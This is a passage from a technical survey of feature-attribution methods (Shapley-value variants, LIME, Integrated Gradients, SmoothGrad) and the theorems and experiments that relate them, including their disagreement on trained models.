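The experiments on both sides do little to settle the argument, because each team measured errors against its own definition and so showed that the other definition gives different numbers. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured errors against what are in fact the models' interventional Shapley values, while Aas and colleagues measured them against conditional Shapley values.

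In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer test, because the way they generated the data determined the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features read the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, so an explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features. Interventional Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed much less often. But the test is about what makes a point unusual in the data, and conditional removal suits that kind of question.

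Sundararajan and Najmi dispute the idea that there is a single correct Shapley value. They list nine lines of work that apply it or a close variant to models, most of them to the same attribution problem, with very different results. Even drawing the absent features' values from the data can mean more than one thing. Suppose f = x₁x₂, with half the cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). If both absent values are drawn together from one case, the average output is 0.5. If each is drawn separately, it is 0.25. The attributions for the prediction at (1, 1) then sum to 0.5 or 0.75, respectively.

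They also show that conditional removal is fragile when data are sparse. If no other patient in a dataset shares this patient's exact blood pressure, age or weight, then keeping any one of these features leaves only this patient to average over. The feature added first therefore gets the full difference, and all features get equal scores. In a dataset of 442 people with diabetes, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to give body mass index and sex identical scores, although the linear model used only body mass index. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be, much as LIME's scores depend on the choice of kernel width.

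The common version of TreeSHAP falls between the interventional and conditional approaches, because the way it weights a tree's branches accounts for some of the correlation between features. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, its error was 1.181, almost the same as KernelSHAP's 1.182. Frye and colleagues likewise found that it roughly followed the interventional values.

### Inputs unlike the training data

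The main drawback of interventional removal is that it runs the model on combinations of features that don't occur, such as a studio flat with eight bedrooms. The model never saw such combinations in training, so it was never penalised for absurd predictions about them. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. They illustrate it with handwritten digits, where keeping some pixels of one digit and filling in the rest from another produces shapes that are not digits.

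The problem grows as the correlations get stronger. Frye and colleagues trained a network to tell young abalone (a shellfish) from old ones using four weights and three lengths, which all rise together. They averaged the Shapley values over the dataset to find each feature's share of the model's accuracy. Interventional removal gave one feature a large negative share, as though the model would be more accurate without it, while conditional removal gave no negative shares.

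LIME has the same weakness when it greys out patches of an image or samples each column of a table separately. Integrated Gradients has a milder form. With a black reference image, it runs the network on darker versions of the whole photograph, while computing Shapley values with the same reference requires images that mix original and black pixels. The darker photographs are closer to something a camera might produce, though Sundararajan and Najmi present the difference as one of degree.

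Interventional scores depend on inputs that don't occur in real data, so two models that always agree on real data can have different explanations. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) consider this arbitrary in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. Suppose two sensors always show the same reading, and one model uses the first while another uses the second. Interventional removal gives all the credit to the sensor each model uses, while conditional removal splits it equally between the sensors for both models. The interventional answer helps an engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor breaks, but the engineer can't confirm it from the models' past predictions.

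There is also a security concern, since someone can build a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither kind of removal is right in general. Interventional removal is true to the model because it describes how the function responds to its inputs, while conditional removal is true to the data because it describes the information each feature's value gives about the prediction, including through other features. The paper partly replies to Kumar and colleagues, who advise against Shapley-based explanations outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

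Their first case is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to the average one at a time and tracked the predicted risk. It fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because the model's log-odds are linear in the features, and in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. But the case does illustrate that changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change its decision.

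The second case is cancer research, where the model is used only to find out which genes matter. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional Shapley values gave some credit to the dropped genes and so found more of the 40 than interventional values did. But interventional values worked about as well when applied to an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated features together. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours to prepare.

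Frye and colleagues provide more direct evidence that conditional values describe the data. They trained a random forest on people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional Shapley value in the original forest, but not its interventional value.

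An analyst may even want to credit features that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using a linear model without body mass index. Body mass index still had a noticeable conditional Shapley value, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features. The same calculation could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, though a simple check of correlations might do so too. However, including body mass index in the calculation lowered the scores of the other features, although the model had not changed. Conditional scores therefore depend on which features the analyst includes.

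*Null importance* (2026) emphasises that the meaning of a zero attribution also depends on the value function. Interventional removal gives zero to every feature the model doesn't use, while conditional removal may give such a feature a nonzero value. With either method, a feature that affects the prediction can also get zero.

### Causal versions

An applicant who takes a better job will have a higher income, but probably also more savings and less debt. Interventional removal ignores such knock-on effects. Conditional removal includes them, but it also counts correlations that run the other way or come from a shared cause. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, therefore use a third value function:

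v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting a feature to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. For example, setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but lowering the temperature doesn't change the season. Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to the program's inputs, which don't affect each other, while Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real features, which may affect each other.

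In the example f = x₁ at (1, 1), the scores now depend on the direction of cause and effect. With a correlation of 0.8:

| Kind of removal | x₁ (used) | x₂ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ or both have a common cause | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The third row applies to a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature (x₁) and ignores the season (x₂). The season gets credit because it affects the temperature. The last row uses only the order in which the cause comes first, so the season gets credit for its whole indirect effect.

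Heskes and colleagues applied this to a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Interventional Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal version also gave weight to the season, which makes sense because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. The asymmetric version gave most of the weight to the season. It is also less stable, because adding a causal link with zero strength can change its scores. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes", such a link changes the scores from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2.

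Work from 2026 disputes both what to intervene on and what to explain. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises both versions. They argue that if x₁ causes x₂, it makes little sense to force x₂ to its observed value while x₁ is still random. They also argue that if the cause always joins first, it can't share the credit for effects it produces jointly with its consequences. Their method, DAG-SHAP, divides the credit among the causal links instead of the features. They show that only DAG-SHAP satisfies a set of four axioms. Those axioms include remedies for the two complaints, so the proof will mainly persuade people who already agree with the complaints.

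Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain the real outcome instead of a fixed model's prediction. Their method sets the other features by intervention but only observes the one it scores. In their example of a diabetes test, the carbohydrates in a patient's breakfast get a score of zero, although a good model would use them to correct the blood sugar reading. That score is sensible for a doctor who wants to know what indicates diabetes, but wrong as a description of the model. The method also takes a lot of computation because it fits two new models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) addresses the related problem that the number of possible interventions doubles with every added feature.

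All the causal versions need information that the data alone usually can't provide. The version by Heskes and colleagues needs only a rough causal order and a judgement about which correlations come from common causes, while those by Martin and Haufe and by Sun and colleagues assume a full causal graph. Mistakes in this information directly affect the scores. In the table above, the direction of a single arrow determines whether a feature that the model never uses gets a score of 0.4 or 0.

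## The three families on the same functions, and the theorems that connect them

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. The table compares the assumptions and outputs of the standard methods. Integrated Gradients has its own column because it uses gradients but measures contributions.

| | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
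| Access needed | derivatives | derivatives | outputs only | outputs only |
| Smoothness assumed | a derivative at the input | no jumps along the path | none | none |
| Reference input | none | one input | grey patches, deleted words or other bins | one input or a distribution |
| Neighbourhood | a vanishingly small one | the line from reference to input | masks, weighted by a kernel | all masks, with fixed weights |
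| Unit of a score | output per unit of the feature | output | output | output |
| Completeness | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model calls | one forward and one backward pass | usually 20 to 300 such passes | often 1,000 or more | 2ⁿ if exact, often about 100 per feature if estimated |

LIME's image software takes 1,000 samples by default, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), which ran it on pictures cut into 50 patches.

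### Three small functions

These differences appear even on functions small enough to work out by hand. In the examples below, every feature has a reference value of 0. LIME uses all the masks, halves a mask's weight for each feature the mask removes, and has no limit on the number of features.

The linear model f = 2x₁ − x₂ outputs −2 at the input (1, 4). The gradient is (2, −1), so x₁ has the larger score in magnitude. LIME and the Shapley value both give (2, −4), so x₂ has the larger score. The ranking reverses, as in the investment example, because the gradient measures sensitivity while the other two methods measure contribution.

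Lundberg and Lee give the example of a model that scores how sick a person is. It gives a score of 0 to a person with no symptoms, 5 to a person with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 to a person with both. How much does each symptom contribute to the score of a person who has both?

- The leave-one-out score is −3, because removing either symptom raises the output from 2 to 5.
- The Shapley value is +1, because a symptom adds 5 if it joins first and subtracts 3 if it joins second.
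- LIME's coefficient is −1/3.

The three methods use the same four outputs but differ on whether the fever raises or lowers this patient's score. The leave-one-out score compares the patient with someone who has one symptom. The Shapley values divide the difference in score between the patient and a healthy person. LIME's coefficient is harder to interpret because its surrogate fits badly. The surrogate predicts about 3.6 for the healthy person, whose score is 0, and 2.9 for the patient, whose score is 2.

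The gradient doesn't exist here, since a symptom is either present or absent. A developer could code the symptoms as numbers a and b (1 if present, 0 if absent) and score them with a formula such as 5a + 5b − 8ab, which gives the right score in all four cases. Its gradient at (1, 1) is −3 for each symptom. But 5(a − b)² + 2ab gives the same four scores, and its gradient there is +2 for each. The sign depends on the formula's values when a and b are between 0 and 1, which never happens for a real patient.

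**A product with a square.** The function f = x₁²x₂ has output 1 and gradient (2, 1) at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), and LIME gives (2/3, 2/3). LIME and the Shapley values treat the two features equally because a mask sets each feature to either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither number. The two gradient methods depend on the function's behaviour at values other than 0 and 1, where squaring changes the result.

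| Method | 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 4) | Sickness score, both symptoms | x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, −1 | undefined | 2, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2, −4 | undefined | 2, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, −4 | undefined | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 2, −4 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| LIME | 2, −4 | −1/3, −1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 2, −4 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| *Difference from the reference output* | −2 | 2 | 1 |

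Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people recruited online to assign credit for the sickness score to the two symptoms. They asked another 52 to divide $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group had earned a dollar for each correct answer by its best member. In both cases, people's answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME or the other methods tested.

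The Shapley values in the second case are $3, $2 and $0. If the second man joins before the first, he adds $4 and the first adds only $1. If he joins after the first, he adds nothing. Integrated Gradients would give all $5 to the first man, because he is ahead all along the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (5, 4, 0). The study is evidence that Shapley values match how people share out credit in simple stories, but it doesn't show that they suit other questions, such as which symptom to treat.

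### How LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out scores are related

LIME's coefficient, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score all come from a single function, which Guillermo Owen introduced into game theory in 1972. Suppose a random mask keeps each feature i independently with probability pᵢ. The expected output is

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ [ product of pᵢ for i in S ] × [ product of (1 − pᵢ) for i not in S ] × v(S)

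where the sum runs over all coalitions S. F is called the *multilinear extension* of the value function v. It equals v when every probability is 0 or 1, and it interpolates between these values elsewhere. For the sickness score, F = 5p₁ + 5p₂ − 8p₁p₂.

F is linear in each probability, so its slope with respect to pᵢ is the expected output with feature i minus the expected output without it. If every feature has the same probability p, the slope is the average effect that Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses to compute Shapley values. For either symptom, it is 5 − 8p. The familiar scores correspond to different values of p:

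| Value of p | What the slope measures | Sickness score: 5 − 8p | x₁²x₂: p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | effect of the feature on its own | 5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Banzhaf value | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | LIME coefficient | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | leave-one-out score | −3 | 1 |
| average from 0 to 1 | Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row is Owen's theorem, which researchers still use to estimate Shapley values, for example in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

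In the LIME row, each kept feature multiplies a mask's weight by 1 and each removed feature multiplies it by 1/2. Dividing these numbers by their sum gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the weighted regression is the same as an ordinary regression on random masks that keep each feature independently with probability 2/3. In a regression on independent variables, each coefficient is the variable's covariance with the output divided by the variable's variance. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, this ratio is the average output when the variable is 1 minus the average output when it is 0, which is the slope of F at p = 2/3.

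Marichal and Mathonet (2010) prove a more general version of this result in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, where the surrogate can also include interactions. Their paper appeared six years before LIME and concerns the power of players in games. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects the result to explanations, noting that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values, Banzhaf values or leave-one-out scores, depending on the weights the user picks.

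The curve 5 − 8p also explains the effect of the kernel width. A wider kernel lowers p towards 1/2, and a narrower one raises it towards 1. LIME's coefficient for a symptom is zero at p = 5/8, which corresponds to a width of about 1.4 if the squared distance is the number of removed features. The fever's coefficient is positive with a wider kernel and negative with a narrower one. Because p never falls below 1/2, LIME gives little weight to what a feature does when most others are absent, whereas the Shapley value weights all values of p from 0 to 1 equally.

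This affects how the methods divide credit for interactions. Suppose an effect of size 1 occurs only if d particular features are all present. LIME's slope for each of these features is p to the power d − 1, while the Shapley value is 1/d. If each removed feature halves a sample's weight, the LIME slope is 0.67 and the Shapley value 0.50 when d is 2. Both are about 0.20 when d is 5, and they are 0.03 and 0.10 when d is 10. LIME therefore gives more credit than the Shapley value to interactions between a few features, and less to interactions between many.

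Hiabu and colleagues show that the same equal split holds when the absent features' values come from data. A feature's interventional Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. Their example is the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with both features standardised and a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero. This zero is an average of opposite effects, because the slope of F for x₁ is 0.4 − 0.8p, which falls from 0.4 when x₁ joins first to −0.4 when it joins last.

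The position on the curve also determines whether completeness holds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe a family of attributions called semi-values, each of which averages the slope of F over a probability distribution for p. A distribution concentrated at one point gives a weighted Banzhaf value, which is what LIME computes in the examples above. The uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, the only semi-value that satisfies completeness for every model. So changing the kernel width can't make LIME complete in general.

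These results assume that the masks' features are independent under the weights. LIME's original sampling procedure and its cosine distance for text both break this assumption, and the Lasso changes the coefficients further, so a score from the actual software may not correspond exactly to any value of p.

### Integrated Gradients as a Shapley value for continuous features

Owen's theorem shows that the Shapley value, like Integrated Gradients, averages a slope along the straight line from "everything absent" to "everything present". The Shapley value uses the slopes of F, which depends only on the model's outputs at masked inputs. Integrated Gradients uses the slopes of the model f itself, including at inputs where a feature is partly present, and its result is the Aumann–Shapley value.

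The two methods agree if f is linear in each feature separately, as x₁x₂ is, because F then equals f along the line. They disagree on x₁²x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1/2 for this function because each feature goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. If each feature instead moves in two half-steps, and all four steps come in random order, the average change due to x₁ is 7/12, or about 0.58. With ten steps per feature it is 0.65, and as the steps shrink it approaches 2/3, the Integrated Gradients score.

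*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) relates the Shapley and Aumann–Shapley approaches in terms of paths. The Shapley approach averages over random walks along the edges of a cube, while Aumann–Shapley follows the cube's diagonal. The average over the walks tends to the diagonal result in the limit if the function is regular enough.

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found that with many samples, LIME's score for an image patch is similar to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. They derived this by studying linear models and simple shape detectors. For a linear model with the same reference, both methods add up each pixel's weight times its difference from the reference. The resemblance can fail for curved functions. In the example x₁²x₂, LIME gives x₂ a score of 2/3, while Integrated Gradients gives it 1/3.

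Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, explain why so many methods agree on nearly linear models. They consider any attribution method with three properties. It satisfies completeness, it gives zero to features that never affect the output, and its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model. For a smooth model, they prove that such a method must return

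gradient × (input − reference) + a remainder

where the remainder comes from the model's curvature. If the model is linear, the remainder is zero and the method has no freedom left. That is why the linear example gives (2, −4) for everything except the plain gradient, which has no reference and doesn't satisfy completeness.

They also give an upper bound on the remainder for methods whose scores change only a little when the model's outputs change a little. This bound grows with the curvature and the number of features, so it may be too loose to be useful for a large image network.

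### Why a surrogate fitted to noise equals SmoothGrad

LIME usually alters inputs by removing features. If it adds Gaussian noise instead, its coefficients become averaged gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simplified version called C-LIME, short for "continuous LIME". C-LIME draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input and fits a linear model to the raw feature values. It doesn't bin the features or penalise large coefficients, and it needs no kernel to weight the samples because the noise already concentrates them near the input.

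The proof has two steps. The noise in each feature is independent, so the coefficient of feature i is again a covariance divided by a variance:

coefficientᵢ = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a random noisy copy of the input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The second step uses Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution:

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) = σ² × average of ∂f/∂aᵢ over the noisy copies

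The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the bell curve at any point a is −(a − x)/σ² times its height. Substituting the second equation into the first cancels σ² and leaves the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples.

For f = x³ at x = 0, the plain gradient is 0. SmoothGrad averages the slope 3a² over the Gaussian noise a, which gives 3σ² because the average of a² is σ². The surrogate's coefficient is the average of a × a³, which is 3σ⁴, divided by σ², so it is also 3σ². With σ = 0.5, both methods return 0.75, and as the noise shrinks, both approach the plain gradient.

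The theorem allows someone who can only query a model to estimate its smoothed gradient, and it means that a proof about one method also applies to the other. For instance, Agarwal and colleagues prove that neither explanation can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. The limit on the rate of change is proportional to the model's steepest slope divided by σ, so more noise gives steadier explanations.

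SmoothGrad and C-LIME can still differ with a finite number of samples. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

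The paper states the theorem for any function, but Stein's lemma fails for functions that jump. For example, a decision tree with one split might output 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. A surrogate fitted to noisy inputs around x = 0 has a slope of about 0.4/σ. C-LIME can therefore give useful sensitivities for tree models when SmoothGrad gives none.

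The result also does not apply to LIME with masks or bins, whose coefficients are closer to contributions than to sensitivities.

### Explanation as local function approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends these connections to eight methods. It describes each method as fitting a linear model g to the explained model f near an input. The fit depends on the *neighbourhood*, which is the distribution of altered inputs, and the *loss*, which measures how far g is from f on those inputs. The explanation is the weights of the g with the lowest average loss.

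Most of the methods based on gradients use a loss that compares the slopes of f and g instead of their outputs. The slope of a linear g is constant, and the constant with the smallest average squared distance from a set of slopes is their mean. With Gaussian noise, that mean is SmoothGrad. The table lists all eight methods, with zero as the reference input:

| Method | Altered versions of the input | What the loss compares |
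|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | all features scaled by a random number very close to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | all features scaled by a random number between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| LIME | masks weighted by LIME's kernel | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | masks weighted by the Shapley kernel | outputs |
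| Leave-one-out | one feature removed at a time | changes in output |

The fit is less meaningful in some rows than in others. For leave-one-out scores, g has one weight per feature and has to match one number per feature, so it copies the scores. The framework also formally requires f and g to take the same kind of input. Han and colleagues acknowledge that LIME breaks this requirement when it uses binary inputs to approximate a model of continuous features.

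#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless a linear model can match f everywhere. Let d be the largest error of the best linear model over all inputs. Then any explanation has a largest error of at least d in some neighbourhood. They prove this by taking the input where the explanation's error is largest and using the line from the explained input to that point as the neighbourhood.

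For the function x³ between −1 and 1, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is ¾x, which is off by up to 1/4. The plain gradient at 0 gives a flat line, which is off by at most 0.001 for x between −0.1 and 0.1 but by 1 at x = 1.

The theorem is less surprising than its name suggests, since it essentially means that a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere. The neighbourhood where the explanation fails may also be far from any input the user cares about. But the theorem does imply that looking for the best explanation is pointless without specifying a neighbourhood. Given a neighbourhood and a loss, the best linear explanation is the one that minimises that loss there.

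#### Recovering a linear model

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test they call *model recovery*. If f is linear, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five return each weight times the feature's value. Integrated Gradients would pass if it left out the final multiplication by the input.

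Masks can also miss a function's behaviour entirely. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and the reference x = 0, so LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out all give x a score of zero at x = 1, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1. Han and colleagues recommend mask-based methods only for binary features, and gradients or C-LIME for continuous ones. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

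This test favours sensitivity over contribution. For 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 4), the sensitivities (2, −1) pass and the contributions (2, −4) fail, but a user who wants to know why the output is −2 rather than 0 needs the contributions.

#### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,938 records with 20 features for predicting a country's life expectancy. The HELOC dataset has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 test cases.

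**Clusters of methods.** They computed each method's explanations twice, first with standard software and then by minimising the loss in the table above. The two versions gave very similar scores. On continuous data, the methods formed two clusters. One contained SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and the other contained LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

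On the WHO data, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights of the linear regression, while the other cluster of methods recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs. The results for logistic regression on HELOC were similar.

**The best method depends on the test.** They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. If a method ranks features well, altering its lowest-ranked ones should change the prediction little. When they replaced these features with zero, the cluster that includes LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The pattern was the same for both datasets, for all the models, and when they altered the highest-ranked features instead.

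The last result matters most in practice, because it means that whoever designs such a test can largely decide which cluster scores best. The tight clusters may be less general. The neural networks barely outperformed the linear models, with 75% accuracy against 74% on HELOC, which suggests that they were close to linear. On such models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem already predicts that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values will agree. The two methods may differ much more on models with strong curvature or interactions, as they do for x₁²x₂.

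#### What the framework leaves out

Some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit the framework. DeepLIFT doesn't fit because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Methods that drop the sign of the gradient don't fit either, since positive weights alone can't reproduce a model with negative ones. That excludes Simonyan and colleagues' original saliency maps, although the signed gradient does fit.

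A more basic objection is that methods with the same form may serve different purposes. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues made this argument about surrogates in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021), a year before Han and colleagues' paper. They compared six methods that explain one prediction by sampling a neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods looked very different, even with the same two-class dataset, network and input. LIME samples around the input, while GSLS samples around the nearest point that the model puts in the other class. KernelSHAP combines the input's values with reference values, so its samples can lie far from the input.

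Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem. A bank customer who was refused credit may want to know how they differ from similar customers who got it, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. These questions call for different neighbourhoods, and knowing that all the methods fit a surrogate would not help either person choose one.

Han and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by proposing function approximation as the common goal. This helps because users must then specify which inputs the explanation should be accurate for. But approximating f in a neighbourhood is a complete goal only if there is a reason to choose that neighbourhood, and the framework doesn't provide one. The Shapley kernel, for example, comes from axioms about fair division, and few people would choose it if they only wanted an accurate surrogate.

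### Unifying work in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends these connections to *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training example influenced a prediction, and *component attribution*, which estimates how much each internal part of a network did. Both fields have their own versions of the methods above. In data attribution, a leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after retraining without a given example. Data Shapley averages such changes over many training subsets. Datamodels fit a linear surrogate that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set, much as LIME does with words.

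The shared mathematics makes it easier to transfer ideas between the fields, but the amount of computation required differs greatly. Masking a word takes one run of the model, whereas removing a training example means training the model again. In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues base their case for a unified field on these parallels, not on a new theorem.

Two other papers concern the form an attribution can take in principle. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) argues that linear, continuous attribution methods all compute a weighted average of the changes that a feature causes, and that they differ in which changes they include and how they weight them. The argument covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME's local fit, but not standard Grad-CAM, which discards negative values at the end.

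Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach a similar result by requiring that the scores be linear in the model and change only slightly when the model's outputs change slightly. Every such score is a weighted sum or integral of the model's outputs, with weights that can be positive or negative. Shapley values with a fixed reference input meet the condition, as does LIME without the Lasso. The plain gradient does not, because adding the ripple 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x) to a model changes no output by more than 0.001 but can change the slope by up to 1,000. This sensitivity is a mathematical counterpart to the noisy saliency maps that led Smilkov and colleagues to average gradients. Their method, SmoothGrad, meets the condition because Agarwal and colleagues' formula expresses it as a covariance with the model's outputs.

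Both papers use their results to build new methods, though these have some drawbacks. Fanale's method combines coalitions with gradient paths, but it generally does not satisfy completeness. For a function that is linear in each feature separately, it assigns only 1/d of an interaction between d features, so its scores for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) would add up to 1/2 instead of 1. Fanale has reported only preliminary tests, on 1,187 images of breast tissue.

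Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive, so they instead choose attributions for models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then add these up to explain any other model. Their simplest choice scores a feature by fixing its value and averaging the output over all values of the others. For the model f = x₁ on inputs between 0 and 1, this gives x₂ a score of 1/2, although the output doesn't depend on x₂. Other choices recover existing methods, so the user still has to decide which choice is appropriate.

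Li and colleagues instead question linearity, the property that most of these unifications rely on. Linear methods must give some very different models the same scores. In the earlier three-feature example, changing the outputs for "A" and "B, C" by the same amount leaves the Shapley values at 30, 20 and 0. Suppose both outputs fall by 100, and someone uses the scores to choose an order for adding the features that keeps the output high after every step. Before the change, the best order was A, B, C, which matches the Shapley ranking. Afterwards, A alone gives an output of −70, so it is better to start with B.

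Li and colleagues prove that this can happen with the Shapley value whenever there are at least three features. They also found two four-player games for which the Shapley ranking gives the best order in each game but the worst possible order for their sum. Their alternative methods choose the additive surrogate that best fits all the coalitions under other measures of error, such as the largest single error. These methods showed promise for ranking in their experiments. But the scores no longer add up across models, so a user can't explain a random forest by averaging the explanations of its trees.

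## How often the methods disagree on trained models

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree on trained models, using interviews, experiments and a user study. They interviewed 25 data scientists who explain predictions daily. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees came from the explainable machine-learning groups of three US companies, so other data scientists may compare methods less often.

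### Measuring disagreement

All but one of the interviewees said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Most instead checked which features ranked highest (21 people), whether the signs matched (19), whether the top features came in the same order (18), and how particular features, such as salary and credit score, compared (16). One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

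Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and we rank the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs:

| Feature | Score from method A | Rank | Score from method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −0.40 | 1 | −0.9 | 3 |
| Income | +0.30 | 2 | −1.2 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.20 | 3 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Savings | +0.10 | 4 | +2.0 | 1 |
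| Age | +0.05 | 5 | +0.1 | 5 |

Four of the measures look only at each method's top k features. With k = 3, the six measures give:

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features that both lists share | 2/3 (late payments, income) |
| Rank agreement | shared top features with the same rank | 1/3 (income) |
| Sign agreement | shared top features with the same sign | 1/3 (late payments) |
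| Signed rank agreement | shared top features with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features that come in the same order | 6/10 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D = 4 + 0 + 1 + 9 + 0 = 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

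These measures are hard to compare across datasets because the values expected by chance differ. Two random rankings of n features have an expected feature agreement of k/n and an expected rank agreement of 1/n in their top k. For one dataset, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features and counted agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. With those settings, feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71, only slightly below the cut-off.

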